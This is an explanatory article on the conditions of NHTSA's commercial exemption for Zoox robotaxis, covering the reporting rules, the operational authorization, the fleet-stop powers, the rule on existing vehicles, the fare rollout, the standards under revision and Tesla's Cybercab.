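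Roy called the reporting requirements "additional", and they go beyond what NHTSA asks of a robotaxi that meets the standards. But at least two seem lighter than in 2025, when Zoox had five business days to report a traffic citation or an unexpected lane departure. Baker Donelson lists both among the events that now go into a monthly report. If that report is still due on the 15th of the following month, NHTSA might not learn of a lane departure for about six weeks. The delay could matter because unnecessary lane crossings led to Zoox's December 2025 recall.

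The age limit may be looser too. In 2025, nobody under eight could ride, and anyone under 18 needed an adult companion. Baker Donelson describes the new condition as a ban on *unaccompanied* passengers under eight. Taken literally, this would let a six-year-old ride with a parent and a nine-year-old ride alone, although the firm may have combined two conditions into one phrase.

NHTSA can use the reports to supervise Zoox, but according to Baker Donelson, the agency said the express purpose of the reporting conditions was to collect data for a national standard on vehicles with an ADS. One company's small fleet will not provide enough data for that, but NHTSA has few other ways to get monthly operating data from a robotaxi company.

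### How the Operational Authorization works

Morrison told Roy that the equipment on Zoox's car exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The agency uses the Operational Authorization to do this.

Under NHTSA's guidance, the first authorization comes with the grant. Zoox's terms resemble those of the demonstration exemption. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars may not drive in bad weather. By the time of the grant, Zoox was giving free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to Motor1. The first authorization presumably covered the cities where Zoox kept driving after the demonstration exemption ended on 4 August.

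Zoox has to ask NHTSA for a modified authorization to go beyond these terms. Freeway driving would be an obvious request. Roy gives the car's top speed as 75 mph, but the original 2025 conditions restricted it to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less.

Zoox expanded its robotaxi operations to Santa Monica less than four months after the grant. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reported on 25 November that the company had started with rides for employees and planned to open a public waiting list before the end of the year. Either the first authorization already included Santa Monica or NHTSA had since approved it.

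Zoox must now publish maps of where its vehicles operate. In 2025, NHTSA kept the approved routes confidential. A map does not show the speed limits or weather rules that apply in a city, so people must look for those in the parts of each authorization that NHTSA leaves unredacted.

Requiring remote staff to work in the United States makes it easier for NHTSA to inspect the operations center and question the people in it. The requirement does not make the staff better at their work, and it does little about the lost connections that Zoox had to report in 2025. Roy's account is unclear on whether remote staff must still be Zoox employees.

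Zoox must also notify NHTSA before major software and hardware releases, but it needs a modified authorization only if a release takes the cars beyond their current terms. This is clearer in principle than the 2025 letter, under which it was hard to tell which updates needed permission. A new software version can still change how a car behaves on streets where it already has permission to drive, and advance notice gives NHTSA a chance to ask questions before that happens.

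### How NHTSA can stop the cars

NHTSA can end the exemption only after making formal findings, but according to Baker Donelson, the agency may modify, suspend or revoke the Operational Authorization at its discretion.

The agency can act more quickly by suspending the authorization than by formally ending the exemption. Zoox could then still legally manufacture the cars but could not run them. The commercial exemption is formally harder to withdraw than the demonstration exemption was, but Zoox's service is about as easy to stop in practice as before.

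Zoox might object to a long suspension by arguing that NHTSA had effectively ended the exemption without making the findings the law requires. NHTSA could reply that Congress allowed it to set the terms it considers appropriate, and that continuing oversight was one of them. NHTSA would have a stronger case if it suspended the authorization over a specific fault and restored it once Zoox fixed the fault. An open-ended suspension without a stated reason would be harder to defend.

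Another condition, which Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch", allows an order to stop the entire fleet if there is an imminent safety risk. In 2025 NHTSA required a remote assistant who could stop any individual car, but stopping cars one at a time is a slow way to deal with a fault in software they all share.

Zoox voluntarily paused its fleet after two collisions in 2025, but it reported no pause after the fire scene in June 2026. Under the new condition, Zoox no longer makes that decision alone. It is debatable whether a fault that appears only in heavy smoke would count as an "imminent" risk on a day without fires. How the cars stop also matters, because a hundred robotaxis halting in traffic at once could block the emergency crews that NHTSA wants them to avoid.

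### The cars that Zoox had already built

In early July 2026, Part 555 still appeared to cover only vehicles built after an exemption was granted. A commercial exemption would therefore have let Zoox charge fares only in robotaxis it had not yet built. Zoox would have had to take its 105 existing robotaxis off public roads in August or ask NHTSA to extend the demonstration.

NHTSA removed this obstacle on 31 July, the day it published the grant. It issued an interim final rule, effective immediately, that deleted the language about manufacturing dates and lets the administrator decide which vehicles an exemption covers. NHTSA reasoned that the Safety Act already gave the administrator this discretion, so the regulation had been narrower than it needed to be. The agency also stopped requiring applicants to submit three copies of each application.

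Under the rule, an exemption covers older cars only if NHTSA includes them in the particular grant. In the guidance it issued the same day, NHTSA still wrote that a grant "generally exempts vehicles manufactured on and after the effective date".

NHTSA's summary of the Zoox grant does not mention cars already built, but the grant almost certainly covers them. Axios reported that the grant cleared the way for Zoox to convert its 105 demonstration cars to paid service. Sidley explained that the interim rule allows a commercial exemption to cover vehicles that previously had a demonstration exemption, as Zoox's fleet did. Zoox also planned to start charging ten days after the exemption took effect. It had built only a little over 100 robotaxis by then, so it can hardly have intended to start paid service with only new cars.

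It is less certain whether the 105 cars count toward the first 2,500. NHTSA applies the limit to exempted vehicles that a company sells or manufactures for commercial use. Zoox manufactured these cars for a demonstration and later used them commercially. The answer makes no practical difference with a fleet this small.

The rule may matter more to other companies. Sidley points out that a manufacturer can now start production before it has an exemption, which was much riskier when Cruise did it with the Origin. The manufacturer still cannot put the cars into service until NHTSA approves, and it bears the loss if the agency refuses. But NHTSA may find it harder to refuse a company that already has a running factory and a thousand finished cars.

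NHTSA first gave the public until 31 August to comment on the rule, but extended the deadline to 30 September at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. It said it would then publish a final rule responding to the comments, with any appropriate changes.

### Fares in Las Vegas

Zoox told customers to expect fares in Las Vegas from 10 August 2026. Motor1 reported that Zoox would charge a base fare plus amounts for distance and time, much as ride-hailing apps do, but gave no dollar figures. The exemption's limit of 2,500 vehicles is national, although Motor1 described it as applying "in Las Vegas", the first city where Zoox expected to charge.

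Smart Cities Dive reported that at the end of July Zoox was still working with Nevada's regulators on the requirements for paid rides. The Nevada Transportation Authority licenses Zoox as an "autonomous vehicle network company". The permit, which followed an interim approval on 18 June 2025, lets Zoox operate within the state under any conditions the authority has set or may add later. Nevada could therefore prohibit or allow fares by changing the conditions on Zoox's existing permit.

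The demonstration exemption was due to end six days before Zoox planned to start charging fares. Unless NHTSA extended it, any Zoox car on public roads during those six days needed the commercial exemption. A company can use a commercial exemption without charging anyone, and Zoox seems to have done so in San Francisco ever since.

In early September Zoox opened its first airport service, which let passengers book rides between the international airport in Las Vegas and nearby destinations (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). A year earlier the public service had connected only five places on or near the Strip. The airport has a steady supply of visitors who need a ride and are used to paying for one, so it is a better test of the business than free trips between casinos.

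### Free rides in California

The federal exemption allowed Zoox to continue its free service in San Francisco, but Zoox also needed California's permission to charge for rides, which it does not appear to have obtained by early December 2026.

The service still grew. On 7 December Maxwell reported that Zoox had added eight neighborhoods, including the Sunset, the Richmond and Bayview, and now ran from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. every day. Only members of its Zoox Explorers program, who receive free rides in exchange for feedback, could travel in the added area, and new members had to join a waiting list. Zoox gave no date for opening the area to everyone. Visitors to its Union Square lounge could take a free loop ride without waiting for access.

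Zoox reported a total of roughly 1 million riders, about the same as it had reported in early August. The total had presumably grown in those four months, so the company was either rounding heavily or repeating an old count. The figure therefore can't be used to tell whether people in Las Vegas rode less once they had to pay.

Maxwell mentioned only one safety concern about Zoox, the July recall over heavy smoke. No newer Zoox recall or federal investigation appears to have become public by then. Four months is a short time for a fleet of this size, and the reports that Zoox sends NHTSA under the exemption would reveal problems that never lead to a recall.

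### The standards that NHTSA is rewriting

Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028, but the company will not need another if NHTSA changes all the requirements that its car does not meet before then. By 30 July 2026, NHTSA had proposed changes to three of the eight standards involved, on defrosting (No. 103), wipers (No. 104) and brakes (No. 135). It had also announced plans to revise four more, on lamps (No. 108), mirrors and backup cameras (No. 111), and sun visors and warning labels (Nos. 201 and 208).

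The remaining standard, on glass (No. 205), was not on the agency's list. Sidley counted all eight standards as under revision, but only seven in rulemakings specifically about vehicles with an ADS. The eighth is probably the glass standard. Even one remaining requirement would make an exemption necessary. If that requirement is the windshield's resistance to abrasion and distortion, though, Zoox could probably meet it by fitting different glass, which would be far simpler than adding a brake pedal.

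After these changes, Zoox could certify its own cars, as it tried to do in 2022. It could build as many as it liked, with no expiry date and without applying to NHTSA. For this reason, Sidley expects exemptions to become less critical over the longer term. The new standards may eventually be more useful to Zoox than the exemption, because its factory could outgrow the annual limit.

NHTSA would give up some control in return. Its powers to approve the cities where Zoox operates, require public maps, require remote staff to be in the country and order a fleet-wide stop all come from the exemption. A robotaxi that met the revised standards would be in the same legal position as a Waymo car, and NHTSA would have to rely mainly on investigations and recalls. Cars that Zoox builds under the exemption stay subject to its terms for as long as they operate. The company could therefore end up running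 two groups of nearly identical cars, with federal limits on where one group may drive but not the other.

Standards for the driving itself could fill this gap, but they are further away than the changes to wipers and mirrors. NHTSA has a three-year, $5 million project with SAE to gather data for them. Sidley considers writing such standards arguably harder than updating the existing ones, and it is unclear what they would look like. Baker Donelson reports that efforts in Congress to update the law for driverless vehicles appear to have stalled. If NHTSA finishes the equipment rules first, companies may be able to deploy cars like Zoox's in any number before any federal standard applies to how they drive.

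### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla did not wait for the revised standards. As of early August 2026, it had not sought an exemption for the Cybercab, and Axios thought it unlikely to. By 4 September, Tesla had self-certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs and NHTSA was investigating, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026).

Stan contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which asked NHTSA for permission and got it. But Zoox asked only after it had certified its own cars and spent more than two years under investigation. Tesla is doing what Zoox did in 2022, with many more vehicles than the 64 covered by NHTSA's investigation of Zoox.

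The lack of a brake pedal is an obvious problem for Tesla. NHTSA's proposal to drop the foot-control rule for cars without manual controls supports the view that such cars do not need a pedal, but it also implies that the existing rule still requires one. Tesla would be much better off if NHTSA issued the final rule before deciding whether the Cybercabs complied, though a new rule would not necessarily excuse cars that Tesla had certified under the old one.

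Tesla could also apply for an exemption, as Zoox eventually did. The interim final rule makes this easier, because NHTSA can now exempt cars that already exist, and 1,000 Cybercabs would fit within one year's limit. But Tesla wants to mass-produce the Cybercab, and the limit of 2,500 a year would be a small fraction of its planned output, so it has more reason than Zoox to wait for new standards.
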